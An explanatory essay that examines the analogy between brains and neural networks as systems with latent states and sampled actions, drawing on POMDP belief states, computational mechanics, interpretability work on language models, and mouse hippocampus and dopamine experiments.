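# Can a neural network's outputs be interpreted as an agent pursuing an objective? Latent-state views of human cognition and the limits of the analogy

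## The comparison between brains and neural networks, and the argument built on it

Writers on artificial intelligence often compare the human brain with artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other current AI. They usually compare both how the two work and how they were formed. A brain and a network each take in information, enter an internal state that depends on it, and produce an action. Evolution shaped brains by favouring whatever helped animals reproduce, and engineers shape networks with an automatic procedure that favours whatever scores well. From these similarities, some people infer that machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, could reproduce what human minds do. Others think the likeness is superficial, or too loose to support a conclusion either way.

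### One step of a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, which engineers call neurons because they loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a "weight", adds up the results and outputs a new number. Training sets the weights automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, gives the example of an image network in which the first layers detect edges and deeper layers combine them into faces.

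A language model is a neural network that takes in and produces text in units called tokens (words or fragments of words). Given the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model splits it into tokens, replaces each token with a list of numbers, and passes these lists through its layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces part of what happens next inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Features that respond to "Dallas" activate features that stand for Texas, which, together with features for "capital", raise the score of "Austin".

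To test whether the model's answer depended on the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The Texas features are a small part of a latent state, an internal condition that is not directly observed from outside, summarises past input and determines what the system is likely to do next. This account is incomplete because a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

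The last layer gives a score z to every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered one group of neurons at a time in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with downloadable weights, and reported such probabilities for capital-city questions. In one run where the right answer was Sacramento, the model gave "Sacramento" 93.8%, "Los" 3.2%, "The" 1.3% and "California" 0.9%. In most of the runs where the right answer was Atlanta, the model gave "Georgia" a higher probability than "Atlanta", in one of them 62.9% to 33.8%.

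The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token. The random draw is called sampling. In the Georgia run, sampling would produce "Atlanta" about one time in three. A program that always took the top-scoring token would never produce "Atlanta" there, and engineers can set up the same network either way.

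A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action a in each situation s, which textbooks write as π(a|s). For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

### One step of a person

A pedestrian stands at a kerb on a wet evening as a car approaches. The light reaching the eye is ambiguous, because a small car nearby and a larger one further away can cast much the same image. The pedestrian's brain estimates the car's distance and speed, helped by what it has learned about cars and perhaps about this road. The pedestrian then either waits or steps out, but might make the other choice on another evening with almost the same view.

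The terms used for the language model also apply easily to the pedestrian. The image is the input, the estimate is (part of) the latent state, the person's readiness to wait or cross is the policy, and the step off the kerb is the sampled action. Applying these terms to a person requires more assumptions, though, because a researcher can read all of a language model's probabilities off its last layer, but nobody can do this for a pedestrian. An observer who says the pedestrian has a 90% chance of waiting has either watched many crossings or taken the number from a theory.

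### How training sets the weights

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining. The network receives passages from an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns probabilities to the next token. The training program compares these with the token that really came next and computes a penalty:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

If the passage continues with "Austin" and the network gave "Austin" a probability of 0.25, the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 1.39. With a probability of 0.9, it would have been about 0.11. A procedure called backpropagation calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss. The program then shifts each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats the process over billions or trillions of examples.

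The product is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Kelsey Piper demonstrated this with GPT-2, an early and weak model, in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026). Asked "who was the president in 1880", it continued as if in the middle of a history book and invented a politician who was "the first president ever to resign under fire". Piper explains that questions in its training data are not usually followed by answers.

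Developers therefore train the base model further. Instruction tuning uses examples in which a response follows an instruction. Reinforcement learning works differently: the model produces outputs of its own, and a person's preference or an automatic check (of a mathematical answer, say) yields a number for each, the reward. The training program then changes the weights so that higher-scoring outputs become more probable. In the simplest version it shifts the weights in the direction

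R × ∇ log π(a|s)

where R is the reward, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that would most increase the log-probability of the action the model took. A large reward pushes hard towards repeating the action and a negative one pushes away from it. Pretraining shows the network which token was right. Reinforcement learning only grades what the network happened to try, so an action that the model never samples earns no reward and gets no direct reinforcement.

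Piper concludes that it is misleading to call today's chatbots next-token predictors, because almost all of their intelligent behaviour comes from the later stages of training. One reader replied below the article that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that almost all the information is already in the base model. They disagree more about the word "prediction" than about how the models work. As the reader insists, a finished chatbot still outputs a probability for every possible next token. After pretraining, those probabilities estimate how a text will continue, but after reinforcement learning they also favour the kind of text that earned reward. "Policy" describes the model at both stages, including the second, where "prediction" fits less comfortably.

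### The argument in four steps

With these terms in hand, the inference from the comparison to a conclusion about human cognition runs as follows.

1. Brains and neural networks both turn input into a latent state and sample actions from it.
2. Evolution shaped brains as reward-driven training shapes networks.
3. Systems with the same form and the same kind of origin can perform the same functions.
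4. So machine learning can functionally reproduce human cognition.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is false if read literally. Two identical networks trained by the same method, one on chess and the other on translation, cannot perform each other's tasks. A defender has to mean that a system of the right form *could* perform the function with the right training, which is much more plausible. The dispute is then whether suitable data and a suitable training signal exist for everything that human minds do, which premises 1 and 2 leave open.

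Antikythera's *Ourselves* lists differences that neuroscientists raise against the comparison, which pose a further difficulty for "the same form". Real neurons communicate in spikes, while artificial ones pass continuous values. Real neurons and synapses are also vastly more complicated than their artificial counterparts, and backpropagation is not biologically plausible. Deep networks may have hundreds of layers, while a brain often has time to pass a signal through only a few synapses before the body must move. These differences are compatible with premise 1, which is abstract enough to ignore how the parts work, but they count against premise 3 if any of them matters for function. Step 4 is also ambiguous, because "functionally reproduce" might mean anything from matching people's behaviour on a set of tests to having the same internal causal organisation.

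Whether an observer can interpret a network's outputs as those of an agent pursuing an objective is a separate question. A chess program reproduces very little of human cognition, yet its opponent benefits from assuming it is trying to win. Conversely, a network might match human conversation perfectly by predicting what thousands of different speakers would say, without any single objective behind its outputs.

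Piper makes a claim of this second sort when arguing that, for almost any task on a computer, the best way to predict Claude, Anthropic's model, is to ask what a very smart and very motivated human would do. Another reader of The Argument found this hyperbolic and asked whether anyone would give Claude's coding agent a credit card and let it book their flights. They could settle this disagreement by watching what the system does, without deciding whether it works like a brain. The label "agent" doesn't settle the matter either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as systems designed to pursue goals that users typically specify, but that description is about what the builders intended.

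### Alexander's nested levels

The clearest recent statement of the comparison is *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a February 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. It argues against the view that language models are "just" next-token predictors, or "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a well-known critical paper. In a passage quoted in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a co-author of that paper explains the metaphor by describing training: the model gets a reward for correctly predicting the next piece of text, and ends up associating each piece with numeric information about the sequences in which it tends to occur. Alexander thinks such critics confuse the process that produced a system with what goes on inside it. To separate the two, he sets out several levels, each with a human and an artificial version.

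| Level | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer optimisation | Evolution selects for survival and reproduction | Companies design models for profit |
| Learning | The brain learns by predicting the next sense-datum | The network learns by predicting the next token |
| What the learning builds | A world model and ordinary reasoning | Probably a world model too |
| Low-level mechanism | Doughnut-shaped patterns of activity in cells that track location | Helical curves that track position in a line of text |

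A genome cannot contain the vocabulary of a person's native language or the face of a particular mother. It could in theory contain other things, such as how to walk, but it is too small for that to be worthwhile. Evolution instead supplied algorithms for learning from experience. Alexander thinks the most powerful of these is predictive coding, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. Prediction builds a world model, meaning internal structure from which a system can work out what will follow from events and actions. For example, the best way to predict what you will see and feel on meeting a tiger is to know things about tigers. A child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", though Alexander admits that this is oversimplified. An adult doing sums, however,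 carries the one without any sense of predicting anything.

Alexander's example for the lowest level is Anthropic's finding about how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is literally next-token prediction, since the line break is itself a token. The model must track how many characters the line already contains. A separate feature for each possible count would use about a hundred dimensions, and a single feature that grew with the count would be too coarse. The network instead represents the count along a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares quantities by rotating the curve. Training for prediction produced this mechanism, but someone who knew only the training objective would be unlikely to guess it. The Texas features in the Dallas example are a simpler case of the same point.

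Alexander concludes that no level supports the claim that humans do "REAL THOUGHT" while AIs merely predict tokens. This is much weaker than step 4. It removes one argument for a difference in kind but leaves room for others; Alexander expects some algorithmic differences between people and AIs, and allows that some may be important. It also does not imply a human-level machine. In the June 2026 post *My AI Opinions*, Alexander still called AI "confused, unagentic" and prone to hallucination, and put the chance of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034. These hedged forecasts imply that Alexander does not think the comparison with brains settles the matter.

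Alexander writes that calling an AI a mere next-token predictor is like calling people mere survival-and-reproduction machines because evolution selected for survival and reproduction. A monk who takes a vow of celibacy does so with a brain that evolution optimised for having children. Alexander calls the comparison his most compelling analogy but admits that it mixes two levels, since reproduction belongs to the outer level and next-token prediction to the learning level. He keeps it as a teaching device because critics may not yet have learned that humans predict sense-data.

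The flaw matters more than this suggests. If the levels are matched properly, the next-token predictor corresponds to the brain as a predictor of sense-data, and the reply then depends on predictive coding being roughly right about brains. The monk example still shows that a product of optimisation need not pursue what it was optimised for, but this is a general point about optimisation that doesn't require brains and networks to be alike. The essay also doesn't quite assert premise 2. It treats the AI company as the counterpart to evolution, and the level of learning it describes is prediction, with no separate place for reward-driven training.

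*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) takes the comparison somewhat further, opposing the idea that a model trained on human writing can be no smarter than the smartest of the writers. In an example the essay credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, doctors record cases of a new disease they do not understand, such as a bat farmer who comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors only have to write down what happened, but a model that must reliably predict "fever" before reading it, across many patients, needs something like a theory of the disease. The example makes a good case that the training task does not limit a model to the ability of the people who wrote the text. It does not show that training will find such a theory, and the essay itself says only that the pieces needed for human-level ability may or may not all be in place.

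Premise 1 depends on what "latent state" and "sampling" mean and whether brains and networks have them. Premise 2 depends on how closely evolution resembles reinforcement learning. Premise 3 and the conclusion depend on what would count as reproducing human cognition and whether learning from data can achieve this. The question about objectives needs its own tests, both of what networks do and of what happens inside them.

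## What it means to have a latent state and sample an action

According to premise 1, brains and networks both turn input into a latent state and sample actions from it. Control theorists have an exact form of this description, which Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, write in two lines. If zₜ is the system's internal state at step t, aₜ its action and yₜ₊₁ the next observation, then

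zₜ₊₁ = φ(zₜ, yₜ₊₁, aₜ)

aₜ ~ π(· | zₜ)

The function φ computes the new state from the old state, the new observation and the last action. The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from". The action's probabilities depend only on the state z, so the past can affect the action only through z.

For the pedestrian at the kerb, z would include a running estimate of the car's distance, and y would be the next glimpse of the car. For a language model, the simplest choice of z is the text so far, and φ appends the next token, whether it comes from the user or the model. Theoretical neuroscientists describe brains in a similar order. *Normative approaches to neural coding and behavior* (Hermundstad, 2024) goes from sensory signals to inferences about the environment and then to the selection of actions.

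### Belief states and the tiger problem

These two lines don't specify what the state is about. The standard way to specify it is with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of acting without seeing everything that matters. The world is in one of several hidden conditions. An action may change the condition, and it produces an observation that depends on the new condition, both with known probabilities. Each action in each condition has a reward, which here only defines what counts as doing well and isn't used for training. "Markov" means that the next condition depends only on the present one and the action.

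Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, divide the decision-maker into two parts. A state estimator keeps a belief state b, which gives a probability b(s) to every hidden condition s. A policy then turns the belief state into an action. After action a and observation o, the estimator applies Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

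The sum gives the probability that the action has left the world in condition s′, before taking the observation into account. O is the probability of the observation if s′ is the true condition, so conditions that made the observation likely gain weight. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new beliefs add up to one.

In their tiger problem, a player faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The player gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. The player can also give up 1 point to listen, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After the player opens a door, the tiger goes to a random door and play continues.

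Listening does not move the tiger, so the update is short. Suppose the player starts with a belief of 0.50 that the tiger is on the left, and hears it on the left:

b′ = (0.85 × 0.50) / (0.85 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50) = 0.85

A second cue from the left gives

b′ = (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

If the third cue comes from the right, the belief falls back to 0.85. Each cue from the left multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each cue from the right divides them by the same amount, so a cue from the right exactly cancels one from the left.

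When actions do change the world, an agent's belief can change a lot even if its observations stay the same. Kaelbling and colleagues also describe a row of four cells in which the third from the west is the goal and the other three look alike. A step east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise moves the agent west, and walls at both ends keep it in the row. If the agent starts out thinking the three non-goal cells are equally likely, then steps east twice without seeing the goal, it should be 74% sure that it is in the easternmost cell.

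The policy maps the agent's belief to an action. If b is the probability the agent assigns to the tiger being on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10b − 100(1 − b).

| Cues heard | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Average payoff of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| Left, left, right | 0.85 | −6.5 |

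On the last move of a game, listening gives a reward of −1, so opening the right-hand door is better only if b is above 0.90. The player should listen when b is 0.85 and open the door when it is 0.97. For a game without a last move, Kaelbling and colleagues computed that the best policy is to keep listening until one side has two more cues than the other. If the cue is right only 65% of the time, the difference has to be five.

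Agents with the same beliefs can have quite different policies. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were 10 instead of 100, a player on the last move with a belief of 0.50 would do best to open either door, even though Bayes' rule would still update beliefs in the same way.

### Why almost everything fits the description

The tiger player has a latent state in a rich sense, but the two-line definition requires much less. Any system whose output probabilities depend on what it has received and done so far satisfies it. We can write that dependence as f(a | history) and use the whole history as the state z. Then φ adds the newest observation and action to the history, and π(a | z) is f(a | z).

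Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, prove the matching result for models of an environment, where actions are the inputs and observations are the outputs. They compare the resulting state to Funes, a Borges character who cannot forget anything. The latent-state description rules out little, because the construction fails only for a system whose output depends on inputs it has not yet received or whose outputs have no definite probabilities.

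*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) mentions a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. Suppose it turns the heating on below 19, turns it off above 25, and otherwise leaves it alone. At 22 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the room crossed last, so this thermostat has a one-bit latent state.

A lookup table fits too. For the tiger game, it could list an action for every sequence of cues. It would need about a quadrillion rows to cover every sequence of 50 cues, but it would play exactly as the Bayesian player does.

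Even a stone can be described as having a latent state and sampling an action. It has one state, which no input changes, and one action, lying there, which has probability 1. *The Bayesian Agent*, a LessWrong post, places a rock near one extreme, where observations don't affect the internal state. At the other extreme, the internal state is a complete record of observations.

These three systems and the best tiger player all act deterministically. They still count as sampling actions, because a deterministic rule is a policy that puts all its probability on one action, which is how Biehl and Virgo (2022) write such rules in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. Sinha and Mahajan explain that a decision-maker with perfect memory gains nothing by randomising, but one whose state has lost information sometimes does. For example, a robot that follows a deterministic rule based only on what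 it currently sees does the same thing in every stretch of corridor that looks the same. It can get stuck in a loop, and an occasional random turn would free it.

Requiring the state to be about the world does less to exclude the stone than one might expect. Virgo and colleagues prove that if a system and its surroundings can together stay within some set of acceptable conditions, an observer can always interpret the system as having beliefs about its surroundings. A "belief" here is a set of conditions, any of which might be the true one. The observer picks a set of acceptable combinations of system state and world condition that the system and world never leave once inside. When the system is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the world is in one of the conditions that go with x in that set. These beliefs update consistently because the system and world never leave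 the set.

Their own awkward case is a doorstop, which has a single state and therefore a single belief that never changes: roughly, that the world is in an acceptable condition and will remain so. They call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose state changes with each clue. They also stress that the observer chooses where the system ends, what it is trying to do and how it does it. (The claim that a system maximises some utility function can be empty in a similar way.)

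Under the bare description, premise 1 is almost impossible to refute. It is true of brains and networks, but it is equally true of the stone, so it doesn't support premise 3, the inference from a shared form to a shared function.

### A small state that loses nothing

One repair is to require a state much smaller than the history. In the tiger game the history grows with every cue, but the player only needs to know which side is ahead and by how much. The best policy opens a door as soon as the lead reaches two, so a counter with five positions is enough. The sequences "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" put the counter in the same position, and someone who knows the position learns nothing more about the tiger from the sequence. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic:

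Pr(future | history) = Pr(future | state)

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a correctly computed belief state always has this property. The whole history has it too, so the condition must also limit the state's size.

Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of work on predicting chaotic systems, defines the smallest state that predicts the future as well as the complete past does. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield group together all pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future, and call each group a causal state. They measure the memory that a set of states needs by its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of being in each state. They prove that causal states predict as well as the complete past, and that no equally predictive set of states needs less memory. Any set that predicts as well with as little memory is the same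 set under other names, except perhaps for histories with zero probability.

The proof relies on the fact that if a state combines two pasts with different futures, its forecast blends the two and is less certain than a forecast that kept them apart. Any set of states that predicts as well as the causal states can therefore only subdivide them, which never reduces the memory needed.

"Every possible future" is an important part of the definition. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a sequence that repeats 0, 1 and a random binary digit. An observer who joins partway through and sees 0 then 1 knows the current position in the cycle, while one who sees 1 then 0 does not. Both should give even odds for the next digit, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0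 in the second. A causal state must therefore keep these two pasts separate, although a state built only to predict one step ahead could merge them.

The definition extends to systems that act. Rosas and colleagues put two histories in the same state if they give the same probabilities for what follows under every possible sequence of future actions, and show that this grouping gives the unique smallest predictive model. Causal states also fit the two-line definition because the current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next state, as *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) notes.

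Whether a system meets this condition depends on what its state should predict. If the state only has to predict the system's own output, the stone passes perfectly with no memory and the thermostat passes with one bit, but both fail in any moderately complicated environment if the state has to predict future inputs. Premise 1 requires predicting future inputs, because the pedestrian's estimate matters for predicting what the car will do.

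The lookup table is harder to exclude because it behaves exactly as the five-position counter does. An analyst who infers causal states from behaviour alone will find the same five for both. Only inspecting the internals will show that the counter stores a lead while the table keeps a separate row for every history. The condition therefore has to apply to what the system stores and computes, and behaviour alone cannot establish whether a system meets it.

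With this addition, premise 1 could be false, and read strictly it probably is. Neither people nor networks retain everything that bears on the future, so a defender of the premise has to claim that they come close on particular tasks. Language models add a further complication, because a typical one stores values for every earlier token and can access them later, so its total state grows with the text. If it compresses the past, it does so in what it computes at each token.

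### A geometry that matches the possibilities

A compact state could still be an arbitrary code. An engineer could label the five positions of the tiger counter with random words, and the machine would play just as well. In an ordinary counter, the positions are in the same order as the beliefs they stand for (0.03, 0.15, 0.50, 0.85 and 0.97). With three hidden conditions, the possible beliefs fill a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one condition, the centre for complete uncertainty, and a point's distances from the three sides give its three probabilities.

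The second condition is that the system's internal states have the same arrangement as the beliefs. In the version that Shai and colleagues test, a single formula must convert internal activity x into the belief b for every input:

b ≈ Wx + c

where W is a fixed table of weights and c a fixed list of numbers. It's essential that the formula be simple. If analysts could use any formula they liked, a system that merely stored its history would pass, because the formula could do all the Bayesian updating itself. Shai and colleagues, who found such a map in small networks trained on artificial data, also checked that it failed when they shuffled which belief went with which input. Even so, a linear formula may be too strict, since Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found that the language model Llama 3.2 arranges its estimates of an average along a curve.

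This makes premise 1 a claim about representing the world, which is closer to what most people mean when they compare brains with networks. But it is much harder to test, because the analyst must know the hidden conditions and the correct beliefs about them. Sinha and Mahajan note that computing a belief state requires perfect knowledge of how the world behaves, which a system that is still learning does not have. A tiger player who wrongly thinks the cue is only 65% reliable will have a belief of 0.65 after one cue and 0.78 after two. An analyst looking for 0.85 and 0.97 would find a mismatch, even though the player is reasoning correctly from a false assumption. Nobody can even list the hidden conditions for the pedestrian on a wet evening. Researchers can test this condition most cleanly in artificial settings, so a defender of premise 1 has to argue from those settings to cases like the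 pedestrian's.

### A causal role

A well-arranged state might also have no influence on behaviour. A thermometer hanging next to the thermostat tracks the room's temperature far better than the thermostat's single bit, but moving its needle does not turn on the heating. Similarly, an analyst might extract information from a network that the rest of the computation never uses.

To rule this out, an experimenter can change the state directly without changing the input and see whether the system does what the policy prescribes for the new state. If someone moves the tiger counter from a lead of one on the left to a lead of two, the player should open the right-hand door without hearing another cue. Replacing Texas features with California features in the Dallas example was a test of this kind.

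A change in behaviour isn't enough to show that an edit to a network's internal state worked as intended, because damage changes behaviour too. When Sarfati and colleagues pushed Llama's internal state in a straight line to shift the average of its predictions, the spread of those predictions also grew. Moving the state along the curve that such states form kept the spread much closer to what they intended.

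The lookup table also partly passes this test, since moving it to a different row can change its action. But adding one to the counter has the right effect after any history that leaves a door unopened, while in the table an experimenter would have to find a different replacement row for each history. No single change to the table would correspond to raising the probability that the tiger is on the left.

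Premise 3 requires a state with a causal role, because a state's effects are part of how the system performs its function. This requirement makes premise 1 harder to establish for brains than for networks. An experimenter can overwrite any number inside a network and run it again on the same input. In a human brain, experimenters can rarely set a chosen pattern of activity, and they can never repeat the same moment. Even a clean result covers only one variable in one task, such as a car's distance or the U.S. state that contains Dallas.

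## Evidence for latent states and sampled actions in brains and in networks

The Bayesian-brain view is the most ambitious theory of what a brain's latent states contain. It holds that sensory evidence is too noisy and ambiguous to establish what is out there, so the brain combines it with prior expectations to infer the likely causes. Brains would therefore have belief states. Predictive coding is a theory of how nerve cells could make these inferences.

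### Predictive coding, step by step

The areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, form a rough hierarchy, with lower areas representing simple features such as edges and higher areas representing whole objects. Wherever one area sends signals up to another, the higher area also sends signals back. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) explains what the upward and downward signals might do, following a model that Rao and Ballard published in 1999.

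1. A higher area sends down a prediction of the activity in the area below it.
2. The lower area compares the prediction with its actual activity and sends up the difference, the prediction error.
3. The higher area adjusts its estimate to shrink the error, and sends down a new prediction.
4. Much more slowly, the same errors change the strength of the connections, so that later predictions start out better.

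How far an error should move the estimate depends on how reliable the new evidence is. For a single quantity with bell-shaped uncertainty, Bayes' rule gives

new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction)

K = variance of prediction / (variance of prediction + variance of observation)

Suppose the pedestrian's brain predicts that the car is 40 metres away, give or take 4, and a glimpse through the rain suggests 30 metres, give or take 8. The variances are 16 and 64, so K is 0.2 and the estimate moves only to 38 metres. In daylight the glimpse might be accurate to within 2 metres, so K would be 0.8 and the estimate would move to 32 metres.

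The fourth step is also relevant to the objection that backpropagation is biologically implausible. In predictive coding, each connection changes in response to nearby errors. Rao and colleagues point out that, under certain assumptions, these changes converge to the ones backpropagation would make.

Experimenters have found cells whose behavior roughly fits the theory. *Adaptive Intelligence* (Mathis, 2024) describes "mismatch" neurons in the visual cortex, which respond when an animal doesn't see what it should expect to see, and similar error signals in areas that handle touch and movement. In the face-processing areas of monkeys, images that produce a large early response in higher areas later produce less activity in lower ones, as if a prediction from the higher areas had cancelled it. The mismatch neurons are better evidence, because neural activity can fall for reasons unrelated to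 prediction.

This evidence supports prediction errors in parts of the cortex. As an account of the whole brain, predictive coding faces two serious disputes, one about hidden causes and one about action. Spaak (2021), in *The “Bayesian” brain, with a bit less Bayes*, accepts that brains track probabilities but denies that they need to infer hidden causes. For example, an agent that can receive 1,024 different observations needs ten bits to give each its own label. If it learns that most observations fall within one quarter of the range, it can use one bit to mark an observation as belonging to that quarter and eight to specify where, which saves a bit most of the time. An outside observer might say the agent has inferred a cause that produces observations in that region. Spaak thinks this description is optional, since the agent has only learned which observations to expect. The dispute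 is hard to settle by experiment because a good enough model of observations will often behave like a model of their causes.

Predictive coding has trouble explaining action, because an animal that only minimised its prediction errors could sit in a dark, silent room until it starved. Supporters of active inference, which extends predictive coding to action, answer that an animal's built-in predictions include being warm and fed, so hunger is a prediction error that eating removes. Spaak objects that this work has ended up conflating expectations with desires.

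Alexander's comparison relies on predictive coding. The evidence is good enough to say that brains learn partly by prediction, but not that prediction is their main way of learning.

### A state machine in the mouse hippocampus

A latent state is easiest to recognise when two situations look the same but require different behaviour. Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, built a task of this kind for 11 mice. Each mouse ran on a ball with its head fixed while screens showed a 230-centimetre virtual corridor. One of two wall patterns near the start indicated whether licking would bring water at a near or a far reward zone. The corridor otherwise looked the same on every trial, so the mouse had to remember the pattern after passing it.

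The researchers recorded an average of about 4,700 cells per session in part of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, and tracked nearly 4,000 of them from session to session. At first, places that looked alike produced similar activity. As the mice learned, the activity for these places became different, typically in the same order. It first differed between the plain grey stretches within a corridor. It then differed between near and far trials in the stretch before the far reward zone, and last in the stretch before the near one. The mice also licked more accurately over the same period.

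Hippocampal activity for the two kinds of trial never separated at the very beginning and end of the corridor. A mouse at the start doesn't yet know which pattern is coming, and after the reward the old pattern doesn't help it predict the next trial. The hippocampus therefore came close to the grouping defined by the theory of causal states, in which two pasts share a state exactly when they lead to the same predictions about the future.

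Sun and colleagues call the result a state machine, a set of distinct states with learned transitions between them. They tested this by occasionally lengthening the grey stretches for three trained mice. On near trials, cells that normally fired just before the near reward zone kept firing through the extra distance. On far trials, activity moved ahead to the pattern for the stretch before the far zone, then jumped back when the near zone came into view. The walls were plain grey throughout, so what the mice saw doesn't explain the difference.

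The researchers then trained several artificial models to predict the next sight in the corridor. The most successful was a clone-structured causal graph, a type of hidden Markov model, which is like the POMDP described earlier but without actions or rewards. It has 100 possible hidden states for each thing the mouse can see, and it learns which state tends to follow which.

| Model | Did it end with separate states, as the mice did? | Did it separate them in the same order? |
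|---|---|---|
| Clone-structured causal graph | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrent network with competing (softmax) units | Yes | No |
| Spiking network with a local learning rule | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network with ordinary units | No | Did not reach them |
| LSTM, an older design for sequences | Only when training penalised overlap | Not shown |
| Transformer, the design behind most language models | No | Did not reach them |

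The transformer's failure doesn't show that transformers lack latent states. The model predicted the next sight accurately, so it must have distinguished near trials from far ones somewhere. But its activity for the two overlapped heavily, because accurate output only requires a difference along the few dimensions that the output layer reads. This overlap is evidence against premise 3 if "same function" is supposed to imply the same internal organisation.

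The match with the mice also has limits. The order of learning is an average, and individual mice varied. The recordings do not show whether the hippocampal states caused the licking, because the researchers changed the corridor but did not directly manipulate hippocampal activity.

### Dopamine and beliefs about hidden conditions

Other experiments look for belief states indirectly, through a signal that ought to depend on them. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond strongly to rewards that are better than predicted, and their activity resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning called the reward prediction error:

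δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the predicted total of future reward, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. If the animal is unsure what state the world is in, both V and the dopamine response should depend on its beliefs about that state.

Starkweather and colleagues tested this in 2017. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment in detail. Mice smelled an odour and received a drink between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. In one version the drink always came, so the longer a mouse had waited, the sooner it could expect the drink, and later drinks produced smaller dopamine responses. In the other version, 10% of trials had no drink, and later drinks produced larger responses.

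Bayes' rule explains the reversal. A mouse in the second version should start out 90% confident that a drink is coming. Suppose it has waited past the point by which nine out of ten drinks arrive. Its confidence should now be

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.47

so a drink at this point is a real surprise.

*Belief state representation in the dopamine system* tested a different kind of uncertainty, about whether the current block of trials gave small or large rewards. Each block had five identical trials, and the eleven mice smelled the same odour in both kinds of block, so only the rewards revealed which kind it was. Their dopamine responses changed over the block much as they would if the mice were inferring its type from the rewards.

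Experiments in which mice choose between two options support the same conclusion with evidence from actions. A simple learner updates the value of an option only after trying it, whereas a mouse that infers which option is currently good can learn about one from the result of the other. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* used this difference to distinguish inference from simple learning, and reported that inference strongly influenced dopamine. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* compared many models and found that those with Bayesian beliefs fitted both the choices and the dopamine release better than the alternatives.

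*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* explains how a reward can affect the next choice simply by giving information about the state of the world. In its example, people behave differently on Saturdays because they know what day it is, without relearning the value of going to work. Dopamine may reflect such beliefs about the state without causing the change in choice.

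Hennig and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one moment to the next, to predict future reward in the odour tasks. Although the networks never received the correct beliefs or any instruction to compute them, their error signals became nearly identical to those of a model that used explicit Bayesian beliefs.

The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the correct beliefs a linear formula could recover from the networks' activity. They used R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a formula that does no better than always guessing the average. Trained networks with 50 units reached 0.61 in the task without omissions and 0.67 in the task with them. Untrained networks already reached 0.38 and 0.41, because a random network also retains traces of its recent input, so training accounts for only part of the match. A better sign of learning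 was how long activity took to settle after an odour compared with after a reward. The order of these two times matched the order expected from correct beliefs in every trained network, but not in the untrained ones.

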